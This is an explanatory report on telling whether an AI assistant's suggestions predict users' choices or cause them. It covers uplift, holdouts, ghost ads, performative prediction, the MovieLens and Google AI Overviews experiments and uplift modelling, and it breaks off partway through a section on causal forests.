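# Telling whether an AI assistant's suggestions predict users' choices or cause them

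## What is the difference between predicting a choice and causing it?

When a user chooses a product, route or reply that an AI assistant suggested, the assistant may have predicted a choice the user would have made anyway, or its suggestion may have caused the choice. Telling the two apart is a problem in causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with what would have happened under other conditions. Most of the working methods come from medicine, marketing and research on recommender systems (the software that picks which products or videos to show someone). They compare what people choose when given a suggestion to what they choose without one.

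Suppose an assistant suggests a hotel to 100 users and 60 of them book it. In one case, the hotel is the venue of a conference that most of these users are attending, and 57 of them would have booked it without the suggestion. In another, it is a little-known guesthouse, and only 15 would have booked it without the suggestion. The acceptance rate, the share of shown suggestions that users follow, is 60% in both cases.

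The acceptance rate, p1, is the share of users who choose an option when the assistant suggests it. The baseline rate, p0, is the share who choose it without the suggestion. The uplift, p1 − p0, is the change the suggestion causes in the probability of choosing the option. The attributable fraction is the uplift divided by the acceptance rate, (p1 − p0)/p1.

| | Conference hotel | Guesthouse |
|---|---|---|
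| Acceptance rate (p1) | 60% | 60% |
| Baseline rate (p0) | 57% | 15% |
| Uplift (p1 − p0) | 3 points | 45 points |
| Attributable fraction | 5% | 75% |

Uplift is measured across all users who see the suggestion, and the attributable fraction only across those who accept it, so one can be small while the other is large. If 4 users in 100 accept a suggestion and 1 of them would have chosen the option anyway, the uplift is 3 percentage points, as small as for the conference hotel, but the attributable fraction is 75%, as large as for the guesthouse.

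The attributable fraction comes from epidemiology, where *Calculating confidence intervals for impact numbers* expresses it as one minus the ratio of the risk among unexposed people to the risk among exposed people. Greenland and Robins showed in 1988, as *Causal models in epidemiology* recounts, that the usual calculation measures only excess cases, which are generally fewer than the cases to which the exposure contributed. One reason is that an exposure may bring forward an illness that would have come later anyway. Likewise, if a suggestion leads a user to book the guesthouse in January rather than March, that booking adds nothing to the uplift when the analyst counts bookings up to April.

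### Potential outcomes and random assignment

Nobody can observe the baseline rate for the people who received the suggestion. Statisticians therefore define two potential outcomes for each user: Y(1), what the user would choose if shown the suggestion, and Y(0), what they would choose if not shown it. Code booking as 1 and not booking as 0. The effect on one user is Y(1) − Y(0), and *Online Evaluation Methods for the Causal Effect of Recommendations* (2021) points out that it can take only three values. It is 1 for someone who books only because of the suggestion, 0 for someone whose choice is the same either way, and −1 for someone whom the suggestion puts off. Uplift is the average of these values, so positive and negative effects offset each other, and it can at most put bounds on the probability that the suggestion caused any one person's booking.

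For any one choice, we can observe what a user does with a suggestion or without it, but never both. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. He considered a light switch as an apparent exception. Flicking it on and off seems to show both outcomes for the same room, but this assumes that nothing else about the room changes, and nobody would trust that assumption if the light had been flickering by itself. The assumption is harder to justify for people. An assistant could suggest a guesthouse on Monday and not on Tuesday, but a user who booked on Monday has no reason to book again, so Tuesday doesn't show what they would have done on Monday without the suggestion.

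Holland's "statistical solution" is to estimate the average effect over a population instead of the effect on each individual. The average of Y(1) − Y(0) equals the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0), so the two averages can be estimated from different people. Users who see the suggestion provide an estimate of p1, and users who do not see it provide an estimate of p0. The two groups must be what epidemiologists call exchangeable. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, explains this as a requirement that each group be a substitute for the other, so that the untreated people behave as the treated people would have behaved without the treatment, and vice versa. Random assignment secures this on average, because a coin toss does not depend on what anyone was going to book.

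This comparison is subject to sampling error, so detecting small effects requires large groups. With 100 users shown the guesthouse and 100 not shown it, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so an uplift of 45 points is easy to detect. For the conference hotel, the standard error is about 7 points, more than twice the uplift of 3 points. An analyst would need over 2,000 users in each group for that uplift to equal two standard errors.

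Without random assignment, a plain difference between the groups mixes two things. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls this difference the *prima facie* effect and warns that it is generally biased. The arithmetic is short:

observed difference = effect on those who saw the suggestion + difference in baseline rates between the groups

Suppose the assistant suggests the conference hotel only to users whose calendars list the conference, and 60% of them book it, compared with 10% of everyone else. The suggestion caused 3 points of this 50-point difference. The other 47 points arise because the assistant picked people who were already going to the conference.

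Companies often publish figures of this kind, as Amazon does for its shopping assistant, which it renamed from Rufus to Alexa for Shopping in May 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse*, reported that, according to the chief executive, the assistant's US users spend 50% more per order than other US customers. Amazon also states that customers who use the assistant while shopping are over 60% more likely to buy something on that trip. One of Amazon's sample questions for the assistant is whether a certain blender crushes ice, and someone who wants to know that is probably closer to buying a blender than someone who is just browsing. If 16% of the trips on which people open the assistant would have ended in a purchase anyway, against 10% of other trips, the whole 60% gap would appear even if the assistant changed nothing. Fortune (2025)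 reported the 60% figure beside a separate one, an expected $10 billion or more a year in "incremental" sales. "Incremental" means uplift, which can't be estimated by comparing users with non-users, because that comparison doesn't show what the users would have bought without the assistant.

### Correlated demand

This bias arises whenever the assistant is good at its job. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) describes a shopper who comes to Amazon for winter gloves, notices a winter hat among the recommendations and clicks on it. Simply counting clicks would attribute that visit to the recommender. But people who want winter gloves tend to want hats too, and this shopper might have searched for one anyway. Sharma and colleagues call this problem correlated demand. When interest in the product on the page is correlated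 with interest in the recommended product, the count includes visits that would have happened without the recommendation. A list headed "Customers who bought this also bought" depends on this correlation because it is based on past joint purchases.

The error can be large. Click counts had led to estimates that recommenders generate roughly 10–30% of a site's activity and revenue. Sharma and colleagues compared these estimates with a field experiment on a Latin American shopping site, which randomly gave or withheld recommendations for 600,000 users over a month. The recommendations raised pageviews per user by 5–9%. The comparison is rough because the sites differ, but only the experiment's figure subtracts the activity that would have happened without recommendations.

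According to *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (2020), most recommenders pick items that the user is likely to buy, on the assumption that a recommendation increases this probability in proportion to what it already was. That assumption has given designers a reason to ignore the baseline, but it cannot hold when the baseline is high, because uplift can never exceed 1 − p0. If a customer has a 0.95 probability of buying coffee this week without a suggestion, a suggestion can add at most 5 percentage points. An assistant that suggested only what its users were certain to choose anyway would have a perfect acceptance rate and an uplift of zero.

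### Learning and steering

So far the prediction and the suggestion have been separate things. In a deployed system they usually merge: the model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the site therefore displays the video prominently, and the display makes watching more likely. Researchers call predictions that influence their own targets performative. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split the error of such a model into a part that depends on foresight and a part that depends on influence:

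PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Here φ stands for the parameters of the model now in use and θ for those of a new model that might replace it. D(φ) is the distribution of data, meaning what visitors are like and what they do, that results from running φ, and D(θ) is the distribution that results from running θ. Risk(θ, D) is the average loss, or prediction error, of model θ on data from D. PR(θ), the performative risk, is the error of θ on the data that result from running θ. The equation only adds and subtracts the same quantity, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call it a tautology, but it shows two separate ways a model can score well. A model can lower the first term by learning, which means fitting people's current behaviour better, or make the bracket negative by steering, which means moving people's behaviour towards its predictions, whether or not anyone intends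 this.

The hotel numbers also apply to a video site. Suppose that under a model φ, visitors have to search for a certain video. Another model, θ, predicts that all of 100 visitors will watch it, so the site puts it at the top of their pages. A wrong prediction counts as 1 and a right one as 0. Once θ is running, 60 visitors watch, so the error is 0.40. If 57 would have found and watched the video under φ, the first term is 0.43 and the steering term is 0.40 − 0.43 = −0.03. If only 15 would have watched it under φ, the first term is 0.85 and the steering term is −0.45. The two terms add up to 0.40 in both cases. In this simple set-up, the steering term is the uplift with its sign reversed. An engineer who monitors accuracy after launch sees the same figure whether most of the viewing would have happened anyway or the model caused most of it.

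The steering term measures a change relative to φ, so it equals the uplift here only because φ did not promote the video. As Holland insisted, the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause. The steering term can also be positive, as when a navigation service predicts that a road will be clear and the prediction fails because drivers switch to that road.

Accuracy after deployment establishes little, since a model's predictions can hold up partly because acting on them did harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. The model predicts short survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy, even though fast-growing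 tumours respond better to it. These patients now die sooner than they would have with treatment. That widens the survival gap between the two groups, and the model separates long survivors from short ones at least as well as before.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result that points towards a remedy. A model is well calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 57%, the outcome occurs 57% of the time. In their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before deployment and after it has left the distribution of outcomes unchanged. So a comparison across the launch date holds information that accuracy after launch lacks, provided that nothing else changed in the meantime. On a video site that is a lot to ask (a film's release or a school holiday would spoil it). Keeping φ for a random set of visitors, while recording what θ would have predicted for them,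 removes the need for the assumption.

Ordinary logs seldom contain that variation. If an assistant's prediction is a fixed function of a user's characteristics, users with the same characteristics all receive the same prediction, so there is no comparable user who received a different one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore stress recording the predictions as well as the outcomes. They report that the causal effect is guaranteed to be recoverable when the predictions are suitably randomised, and in some other settings, but not when the prediction function is continuous and deterministic.

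Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, find a more general trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In the worst case they analyse, an app's existing users fulfil its predictions while the wider population of potential users negates them, so success in predicting current users can mislead about everyone else. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also notes that the basic theory assumes people respond to each model as if it were the first ever deployed. This leaves out much of what happens when a company retrains an assistant for months on choices that its own suggestions helped to produce.

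### Choices, beliefs and preferences

A suggestion can change what people do, what they think about an option, or what they want, and these changes need not go together. The user who books the guesthouse may have taken the suggestion to avoid searching, without forming a new opinion of the place, in which case only the choice has changed. If the assistant mentioned that the rooms face a quiet courtyard, a belief has changed too. A user who always wanted to sleep well is then acting on the same preference with better information, or with worse information if the courtyard is actually noisy. A changed preference would be a lasting shift in what the user favours, such as a new liking for small guesthouses that continues on later trips when no assistant is involved.

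Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, make similar distinctions about advertising inside AI-generated answers. They define commercial influence much as this report defines uplift, as the probability that the system recommends a product or the user selects it when there is an intervention, minus the same probability when there is none. They then sort interventions into four tiers: mentioning a product, framing the information about it, redirecting the user's actions, and shaping preferences over the long term. They don't consider all such influence harmful, because a system that points out relevant products may help people with limited attention. They complain that both deployed systems and proposed designs concentrate on product mentions, the easiest tier to observe, while the evidence on the deeper tiers is fragmentary.

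The same imbalance affects the measurement of suggestions generally. Most measurements concern choices, because bookings and clicks are logged. A belief isn't recorded unless someone asks about it, and testing whether a preference has changed requires observing people's later decisions made without the suggestion.

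## What should a suggestion be compared with?

In the guesthouse example, 15% of users would have booked "without the suggestion". That could mean the assistant left hotels out of its answer, listed the guesthouse alongside nine others, or suggested a different hotel. Each alternative has its own baseline rate and therefore its own uplift, so the claim that a suggestion caused 45 bookings per 100 users is ambiguous unless the analyst names the alternative.

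Suppose again that 60 of 100 users book the guesthouse when the assistant suggests it. The table gives invented figures for six other groups of 100 users, each with a different alternative.

| What the comparison group gets | Guesthouse bookings per 100 | Uplift (points) | What the uplift measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 15 | 45 | The whole effect of the suggestion |
| The same suggestion a week later, with bookings counted after a month | 55 | 5 | The effect of suggesting it sooner |
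| The guesthouse in a plain list of ten hotels | 35 | 25 | The effect of endorsement beyond exposure |
| A popular chain hotel as the suggestion | 11 | 49 | The effect of suggesting the guesthouse instead of the usual favourite |
| A randomly chosen hotel as the suggestion | 14 | 46 | The effect of the assistant's choice of hotel |
| No assistant at all | 20 | 40 | The effect of the assistant as a whole |

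When people talk about uplift, they usually mean compared with making no suggestion. This comparison is harder to set up than it sounds, because something else tends to take the suggestion's place. If the assistant leaves a guesthouse out of its answer, either the answer gets shorter or another hotel moves up, and each gives a different comparison.

A company that doesn't want to deny anyone a useful feature can give the suggestion to one group first and to a second group later. Bookings in the first week, before the second group receives the suggestion, still allow a comparison with no suggestion. Bookings after a month show only whether an early suggestion led to bookings that a late one would not have.

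Comparing the suggestion with the plain list separates the effect of endorsement from the effect of exposure, which means showing a user an option without recommending it. In the table, 20 of the 45 points come from users learning that the guesthouse exists, and 25 come from the assistant's endorsement. The guesthouse's owner cares about all 45, while the 25 are the relevant figure for someone worried about the assistant's power to persuade.

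When the comparison group gets a rival suggestion, the baseline can fall below 15 because the chain hotel takes bookings from the guesthouse. The uplift then rises to 49 points, although the guesthouse suggestion is no more persuasive than before. It is often better to count an outcome equally open to both groups, such as booking any hotel or being content with the stay. Even then, *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) objects to the common practice of comparing personalised recommendations with a popularity ranking. The personalised group gets items that suit its members better, so the difference mixes the influence of a recommendation with the quality of the item.

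Researchers can compare the assistant's suggestion with a randomly chosen one, which is still presented as a suggestion but doesn't depend on the assistant's skill at choosing. They can also keep the list of options the same and randomly select which one to endorse, as in the sponsored-product experiments covered in a later section.

Users with no assistant turn to a search engine or a travel site and may find the guesthouse there, so the table gives them a higher baseline than users whose assistant left it out. Amazon's estimate of "incremental" sales from its shopping assistant needs a comparison with users who have no assistant.

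Shopping sites have tested whole recommendation features in a similar way. *How Do Recommender Systems Lead to Consumer Purchases?* reports a randomised experiment at an online bookshop, where personalised recommendations raised customers' propensity to buy by 12.4% and their basket value by 1.7%. Most of this gain came through customers' consideration sets, the products they seriously think about buying. In *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products?*, Wan, Kumar and Li (2023) randomly gave a retailer's visitors one of two versions of its site. In the published version of the study, *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search?*, they attribute the higher chance of a purchase mainly to visitors finding products that were cheaper or a better fit, and less to their seeing more product information. Switching a whole feature on or off measures its total effect, but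 separating the effect of exposure from other causes requires either extra assumptions or another group that gets only the exposure.

### What to randomise

The coin toss can decide what happens to a user, a conversation, a single suggestion, or an item for a given user.

Randomising users means that some people get the assistant's suggestions throughout the trial and others never do. Only this design captures effects that build up over time or effects on overall behaviour, such as whether people travel more often. But it needs many users, because people differ greatly in how much they book, and a thousand conversations with one user are much less informative than one conversation with each of a thousand users.

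Randomising conversations gives more units from the same number of people, and each person contributes to both sides of the comparison. The drawback is that users remember suggestions from earlier conversations. A user who hears about the guesthouse on Monday may book it on Thursday, in a conversation that the coin toss assigned to "no suggestion". That booking raises the baseline and makes the uplift look too small.

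The assistant could decide at random whether to make each suggestion. This yields the most data, and each observation lies close to the decision it concerns. But it measures the effect of one suggestion while all the others continue. If the assistant normally names five hotels and leaves one out, most users will book one of the other four. Removing any one suggestion could then have a small effect on whether people book anything, even if removing all five would have a large one.

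Randomizing items within each user works well when a system chooses from a large catalogue. For each user, the analyst randomly selects which films or hotels the system may recommend, then compares the user's choices among those items with their choices among the rest. Differences between heavy and light users don't bias the comparison, because every user has items in both sets. However, the items compete for the user's time and money. A user may watch a recommended film instead of one from the comparison set, which lowers the baseline and exaggerates the uplift (a form of interference, which a later section covers). The design also cannot show whether people watched more films in total.

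### Keeping a record of withheld suggestions

A holdout is a randomly chosen set of users, items or moments for which the system withholds the suggestion. Random selection makes the holdout as a whole comparable to the rest, but the system may not have made the suggestion for most of its members anyway.

Suppose the assistant suggests the guesthouse only to users who ask for somewhere quiet in that town, who make up 5% of users. A company puts 50,000 users in a holdout and leaves another 50,000 as they are. In the second group, 2,500 people get the suggestion and 1,500 of them book. Of the other 47,500, 475 (1%) find the guesthouse by themselves and book it. In the holdout, 2,500 people also ask for somewhere quiet, and 375 of them book, along with 475 of the rest. The overall booking rate is 1.7% in the holdout and 3.95% in the other group, a difference of only 2.25 points.

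Comparing the 60% booking rate among users who got the suggestion with the holdout's 1.7% would give 58 points instead of 45, the same bias as in the conference hotel example. Dividing the 2.25 points by the 5% of users who got the suggestion gives the correct 45 points, but it also multiplies the random error by 20, leaving a standard error of about 2.1 points. If the company knew which 2,500 people in the holdout would have received the suggestion, it could compare them directly with the users who did receive it, and the standard error would be about 1.2 points. Without that knowledge, it would need roughly three times as many users for the same precision.

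Advertisers faced this problem first. An older remedy was to show the control group a charity advertisement in place of the commercial one, which identified the people who would have seen the commercial one. But those displays cost money, and software that targets the people most likely to click would show the two advertisements to different kinds of people. The ghost-ad method avoids both problems. The software runs its normal selection for everybody. When it selects the advertisement under test for someone in the control group, it logs a "ghost ad" and shows the next advertisement in line. The analyst then compares people who saw the advertisement with people who have a ghost ad in the log.

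An assistant can do the same by generating its answer as usual, logging the suggestion with the time and the user's request, and delivering the answer without the suggestion. The log also shows which suggestions the holdout group didn't receive, so the company can estimate uplift separately for hotels, restaurants and flights.

The entries are comparable only if the system selects suggestions by the same rule in both groups and withholding suggestions has not yet changed anything the rule depends on. In a conversation, the second condition soon fails. A user who never hears about the guesthouse asks different follow-up questions, so later log entries come from a conversation the experiment has already altered. The safest approach is to start the comparison when the suggestion would first have appeared and count everything after that as an outcome.

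### The MovieLens experiment

Aridor and colleagues separated exposure from recommendation in an experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by a research lab at the University of Minnesota. The site is non-commercial and does not host films, so it has no financial reason to push one over another.

For each of over 1,000 users, the researchers took the 750 unseen films that the site's algorithm ranked highest. They split these into trios with nearly equal predicted ratings by taking the top three, then the next three, and so on. Within each trio, they randomly assigned one film each to the recommendation, exposure-only and control groups. For six months, only films from the recommendation group could appear among the site's recommendations. In their pre-analysis plan, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021) defined these recommendations as the eight "top picks" a user sees.

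The exposure came from surveys in which the researchers periodically asked users what they expected to think of certain films they had not watched, and how uncertain they were. Answering makes a user consider the film without any sign that the site recommends it. The researchers asked about films from the exposure-only and recommendation groups, including some films both before and after the site had recommended them.

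Most films in the recommendation group never reached the top picks, and the surveys never asked about most of those in the exposure-only group. Across all 754,500 pairs of user and film, being in the recommendation group raised viewing by only 0.6 to 0.8 points beyond exposure. Aridor and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis, limited to trios in which the site had recommended a film or a survey had asked about one, which left about 93,000 pairs. The other films in each trio serve the same purpose as ghost ads, because they could as easily have had the slot. The table gives the resulting shares of films that users reported watching, on the paper's standard measure and on the "robust" measure that Aridor and colleagues prefer.

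| | Standard measure | Robust measure |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Exposure only | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Recommendation | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| Uplift compared with control | 2.4 points | 2.0 points |
| Uplift compared with exposure only | 1.3 points | 1.8 points |

On the robust measure, recommending a film more than doubles viewing compared with exposure alone. The paper's introduction says the probability nearly doubles, which fits a narrower comparison among films covered by the surveys, where recommendation raised viewing from 1.5% to 2.7%.

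Recommendation has a clear effect in every version, but exposure's share of the total uplift depends heavily on the measure. It is a tenth on the robust measure and almost half on the standard one. The fraction of viewings of recommended films attributable to recommendation, compared with exposure alone, is 56% on the robust measure and 36% on the standard one.

Recommendations also raised the probability that a user would open a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 1.2%. Exposure through the survey did not change this probability.

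Recommendations had weaker effects on beliefs. On average, they changed neither a user's uncertainty about a film nor the gap between the rating the user expected to give it and the rating the site predicted. Both fell when the user had been very uncertain about the film. At the highest level of prior uncertainty, the paper's coefficients imply that uncertainty fell by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the gap narrowed by about 0.05 points on a scale from 0 to 5. These shifts were larger among users who had opened the details page, but users were not randomly assigned to open it.

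Aridor and colleagues conclude that recommendations work largely by informing people. A later version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), again finds that information matters more than getting a film considered, especially for less experienced users. But the 2022 figures leave room for doubt. One extra point of expected quality went with about 1 point more viewing, and moving from the most to the least uncertain went with about 3 points more. At those rates, the measured changes in belief would add around 0.1 points to viewing, a small part of the 1.8 that recommendation added. The researchers' partial answer is that the second survey covered only films the user had still not watched, so it left out anyone whom a recommendation had fully convinced.

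Some of the 1.8 points may instead come from prominence and convenience. A film among the top picks may appear on every visit with its details one click away, which is a different kind of exposure from a survey question. To rule that out, the site would have to show a film in the same place on the page without presenting it as a recommendation.

Few companies ask users what they believe about products they have not tried. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) records such beliefs and provides a survey procedure designed to run on any platform with a recommender. One proposed use is to measure how unexpected a recommendation was, given the user's earlier beliefs.

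### Running a holdout from outside

The MovieLens researchers had the cooperation of the people who run the site, and some of them ran it themselves. Agarwal and Sen (2026) had no such access to Google for *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They studied whether AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on Google's results pages, reduce visits to the websites they draw on. An overview is more an answer than a suggestion, but the same method could apply to any suggestion that appears on a web page.

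They built a Chrome extension that edits the results page on the user's computer. In January 2026, they recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a service that supplies paid research participants. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their main browser. The extension also checked the previous 20 days of browsing history, to exclude people who rarely searched or who used the computer mostly for surveys. The pre-registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, planned for about 1,500 people, and 1,065 took part.

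Researchers randomly assigned 396 of them to ordinary Google Search and 374 to a version in which the extension removed every overview and moved the other results up. They sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. The extension then recorded searches, clicks and scrolling for two weeks.

An extension that removes overviews can also record each removal, which gives the researchers something very close to a ghost-ad log. The two groups made 70,132 searches in total. Overviews appeared on 43% of searches in the ordinary group and would have appeared on 41% in the group that never saw them. The similar shares suggest that hiding the overviews did not change what people searched for.

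| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that trigger an overview** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| **Searches that do not trigger one** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches with no such click | 50% | 47% |

Agarwal and Sen calculate that an overview cuts clicks to outside websites by about 38%, not counting clicks on advertisements, which did not change measurably. The extension does nothing to searches that trigger no overview, so those searches serve as a check, and the two groups did not differ significantly on them. In a later account for ProMarket, the researchers put the reduction at 39.8%. They also found no difference in how long people stayed on the websites they visited or how quickly they left.

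Because the researchers randomised people rather than single searches, they could also measure whether people without overviews searched more or less often. They found no change, so the fall in clicks per search means fewer visits to outside websites overall.

The result depends on the alternative, as it does for the guesthouse. Removing an overview from the top of the page also moves the ordinary results up, so the 38% includes the effect of pushing them down. The overview's position seems to matter a great deal. When it would have come first, as in over 80% of the searches that triggered one, hiding it raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. When it would have come lower, clicks were 0.68 with it and 0.69 without. But Google decides the position, and it may place overviews lower for searches where people were going to click through anyway. The hidden-overview group gives some support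 for this. Its members saw no overviews, but they clicked 0.60 times per search when the overview would have come first and 0.69 times when it would have come lower.

A holdout of this kind works best when people don't notice it. In the final survey, over 95% of participants in the two main groups reported no change to their search page or were unsure, and the groups dropped out at similar rates. They also rated their search experience about equally, so hiding the overviews didn't measurably worsen it. The people sent to AI Mode noticed at once. Many left the study, and some installed other extensions to get ordinary results back. Those who stayed were probably the ones who minded AI Mode least, so they were no longer a random group. Agarwal and Sen treat that group's results as exploratory.

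## How does marketing find the people whom an offer changes?

Direct marketers use holdouts, which they call control groups, to measure how many extra sales a mailing brings in. But for a long time they chose whom to mail with models that ignored the control group. Radcliffe and Surry (2011) trace the development of these models in *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees*. The earliest models identified people who resembled existing customers. Later "response" models predicted who would buy after receiving an offer, and counted any purchase within, say, six weeks of the mailing as a response. These responses included purchases by people who had already decided to buy. If the mailing contained a discount coupon, many of them would use it, so the company paid for the mailing, lost part of the price and gained no extra sale.

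Radcliffe and Surry began working on this problem around 1996, and in 1999 they published a way to model the change in behaviour that an offer causes, which they called differential response modelling. Hansotia and Rukstales described "incremental value modelling" in 2001 and 2002, and Lo published a "true lift" model in 2002. Most of these researchers worked independently and chose their own terms, but "uplift modelling" became a common name. *Uplift Modeling* (Moraes, Proença and colleagues, 2023) lists Facebook, Amazon, Criteo, Uber and Booking.com among the companies that have applied it.

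One of Radcliffe and Surry's cases shows why the change mattered, although both men developed commercial uplift software and had an interest in making it look good. US Bank made a profit when it mailed a promotion to all its customers. When it mailed only the 30% whom a response model ranked highest, it gained almost no extra sales, because those people would have bought anyway. An uplift model picked a different 30%, who produced 90% of the extra sales that came from mailing everyone. *Generating Incremental Sales* (Stochastic Solutions, 2007) gives slightly altered figures for what appears to be the same campaign. About 1.1% of mailed customers bought the product, compared with 0.9% of the control group. So roughly four in five buyers would have bought without the mailing, and a model fitted to the buyers mostly describes those people.

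### The four customer types

Marketers sort customers into four types by their two potential outcomes.

| | Would not buy without the offer, Y(0) = 0 | Would buy without the offer, Y(0) = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Would buy with the offer, Y(1) = 1** | Persuadable | Sure thing |
| **Would not buy with the offer, Y(1) = 0** | Lost cause | Sleeping dog |

An offer changes the choices of only persuadables and sleeping dogs, and it puts the sleeping dogs off. Sleeping dogs are common in campaigns to keep customers from leaving, since the customers most likely to leave are often unhappy with the company. Radcliffe and Surry report that one mobile phone company's campaign raised the share of customers who left from 9% to 10%. After the campaign was restricted to 30% of customers, chosen with an uplift model, the share fell below 8%.

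Analysts can't tell which type any one customer is, so they estimate uplift for segments of similar customers. Suppose a company tests an offer on two segments. In each segment, 1,000 treated users get the offer and 1,000 control users don't.

| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Treated users who choose the product | 600 (60%) | 300 (30%) |
| Control users who choose the product | 570 (57%) | 100 (10%) |
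| Uplift | 3 points | 20 points |
| Extra choices per 1,000 offers | 30 | 200 |

If the company can afford only 1,000 offers, ranking segments by acceptance rate would send them to segment A and produce 30 extra choices, while ranking by uplift would send them to segment B and produce 200. The standard errors are about 2.2 percentage points for A's uplift and 1.7 for B's, so the company can't be sure that the offer changes any choices in segment A, but it can be confident that the offer has a larger effect in segment B.

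### From segments to individual characteristics

The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, extends this comparison to any set of user characteristics x:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Here E means the average, and the bar means "among users with". In the example, x is just the segment, so τ(A) = 0.03 and τ(B) = 0.20. With dozens of characteristics, almost no two users have the same x, so an estimator has to pool data from users with similar x.

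*A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modelling and uplift modelling* (Zhang, Li and Liu, 2021) gives three conditions under which the difference in average outcomes between treated and control users with characteristics x equals τ(x), the offer's average effect on those users. Random assignment meets two of them by making the groups comparable and giving users of every kind some chance of being in either. It does not guarantee the third, that an offer to one user leaves other users' outcomes unchanged.

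### Subtracting two models

The simplest estimator, also called the T-learner, fits one model, μ1(x), to the outcomes of treated users and another, μ0(x), to those of control users. The estimated uplift is the difference between their predictions, μ1(x) − μ0(x).

The difference between two accurate models' predictions can still be a poor estimate of uplift. Suppose the models predict that 58% of segment A will choose the product with the offer and 59% without it, when the true rates are 60% and 57%. Each prediction is off by only 2 points, but the estimated uplift is −1 point instead of 3, and segment A seems to include sleeping dogs.

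The models can also rely on the wrong characteristics. Radcliffe and Surry simulated 64,000 customers with two characteristics. The first determined the average outcome without the offer, which ranged from 0 to about 50. The second determined how much the offer added, from 3 to about 8. They fitted one decision tree (a model that repeatedly divides customers into groups) to the treated customers and another to the controls. Both trees used only the first characteristic, because it explained most of the variation in outcomes, so the difference between their predictions was only noise. A tree built to find differences in uplift split on the second characteristic first. But two linear regressions that kept both characteristics came much closer to matching the uplift tree.

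The S-learner fits a single model to all users, with the offer as an input. The analyst then predicts each user's outcome with and without the offer, and takes the difference. The usual safeguards against overfitting pull the estimated effect of the offer towards zero, which helps when the data are noisy but can hide real differences in uplift. The X-learner starts with one model for users who got the offer and another for those who didn't. It uses each model to fill in the missing outcomes of the other group, then fits new models to the resulting differences. It is meant for trials in which one group is much larger than the other.

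### The transformed outcome

Another approach gives every user a number whose average is the uplift, so that any ordinary prediction method can estimate it. Let T be 1 for treated users and 0 for control users, and let e be the probability of treatment. The transformed outcome is

Z = YT/e − Y(1−T)/(1−e)

To see why it works, take the first term. A treated user's observed outcome is Y(1), so YT equals Y(1)T for everyone. Random assignment makes T independent of Y(1), which means that the average of the product is the product of the averages:

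E[YT/e | x] = E[Y(1) | x] × E[T | x] / e = E[Y(1) | x]

The last step holds because E[T | x] is e, the probability of treatment. By the same reasoning, the second term has conditional mean E[Y(0) | x]. Subtracting gives E[Z | x] = τ(x).

*Causal Inference and Uplift Modelling* (Gutierrez and Gérardy, 2017) shows that fitting a model to a modified target of this kind is equivalent, in the limit, to fitting it to the unobserved effects.

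When half the users get the offer, Z is 2 for a user who gets it and chooses the product, −2 for a user who chooses the product without getting the offer, and 0 for everyone else. The average of Z in segment B is (300 × 2 − 100 × 2)/2,000 = 0.20, which is the correct uplift.

The weakness of Z is that its average is a noisier estimate than the plain difference in rates. If a separate coin toss assigns each user, the standard error in segment A is 3.4 points for the average Z and 2.2 for the difference in rates. The noise is worse when the two groups are very unequal in size. If 85% of users get the offer, each control user who chooses the product has a Z of −6.7, and a few such users can dominate the estimate for a small segment.

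### Uplift trees and causal forests

An uplift tree divides users into groups with different uplifts. The algorithm starts with all users and tries many ways of splitting them in two, such as into new and returning customers. For each split, it calculates the uplift in both groups. It keeps the best split and repeats the process within each group.

The result depends on what counts as the best split. Hansotia and Rukstales chose the split with the largest gap in uplift between its two sides. Radcliffe and Surry objected that this favours small groups that show a high uplift by luck, so they divided the gap by its standard error instead. For the split between segments A and B, the gap is 17 points and the standard error is 2.8, a ratio of about 6. A group of ten treated and ten control users might show a gap of 40 points by chance, but the standard error would be around 20 points, so the ratio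 would be only 2.

Single trees are unstable, so analysts usually average many of them. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, used a causal forest to study a trial at the City University of New York. The trial randomly assigned students to receive text and email reminders to renew their applications for financial aid. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37% to 43%. The forest works in three steps:

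1. Draw 3,000 random samples of students from the trial and grow a tree on each, choosing splits that make the effect of the reminders differ between groups.
2. For a student with characteristics x, give each student in the trial a weight that reflects how often the trees put the two in the same group.
3. Subtract the weighted average outcome of the control students from that of the treated students.

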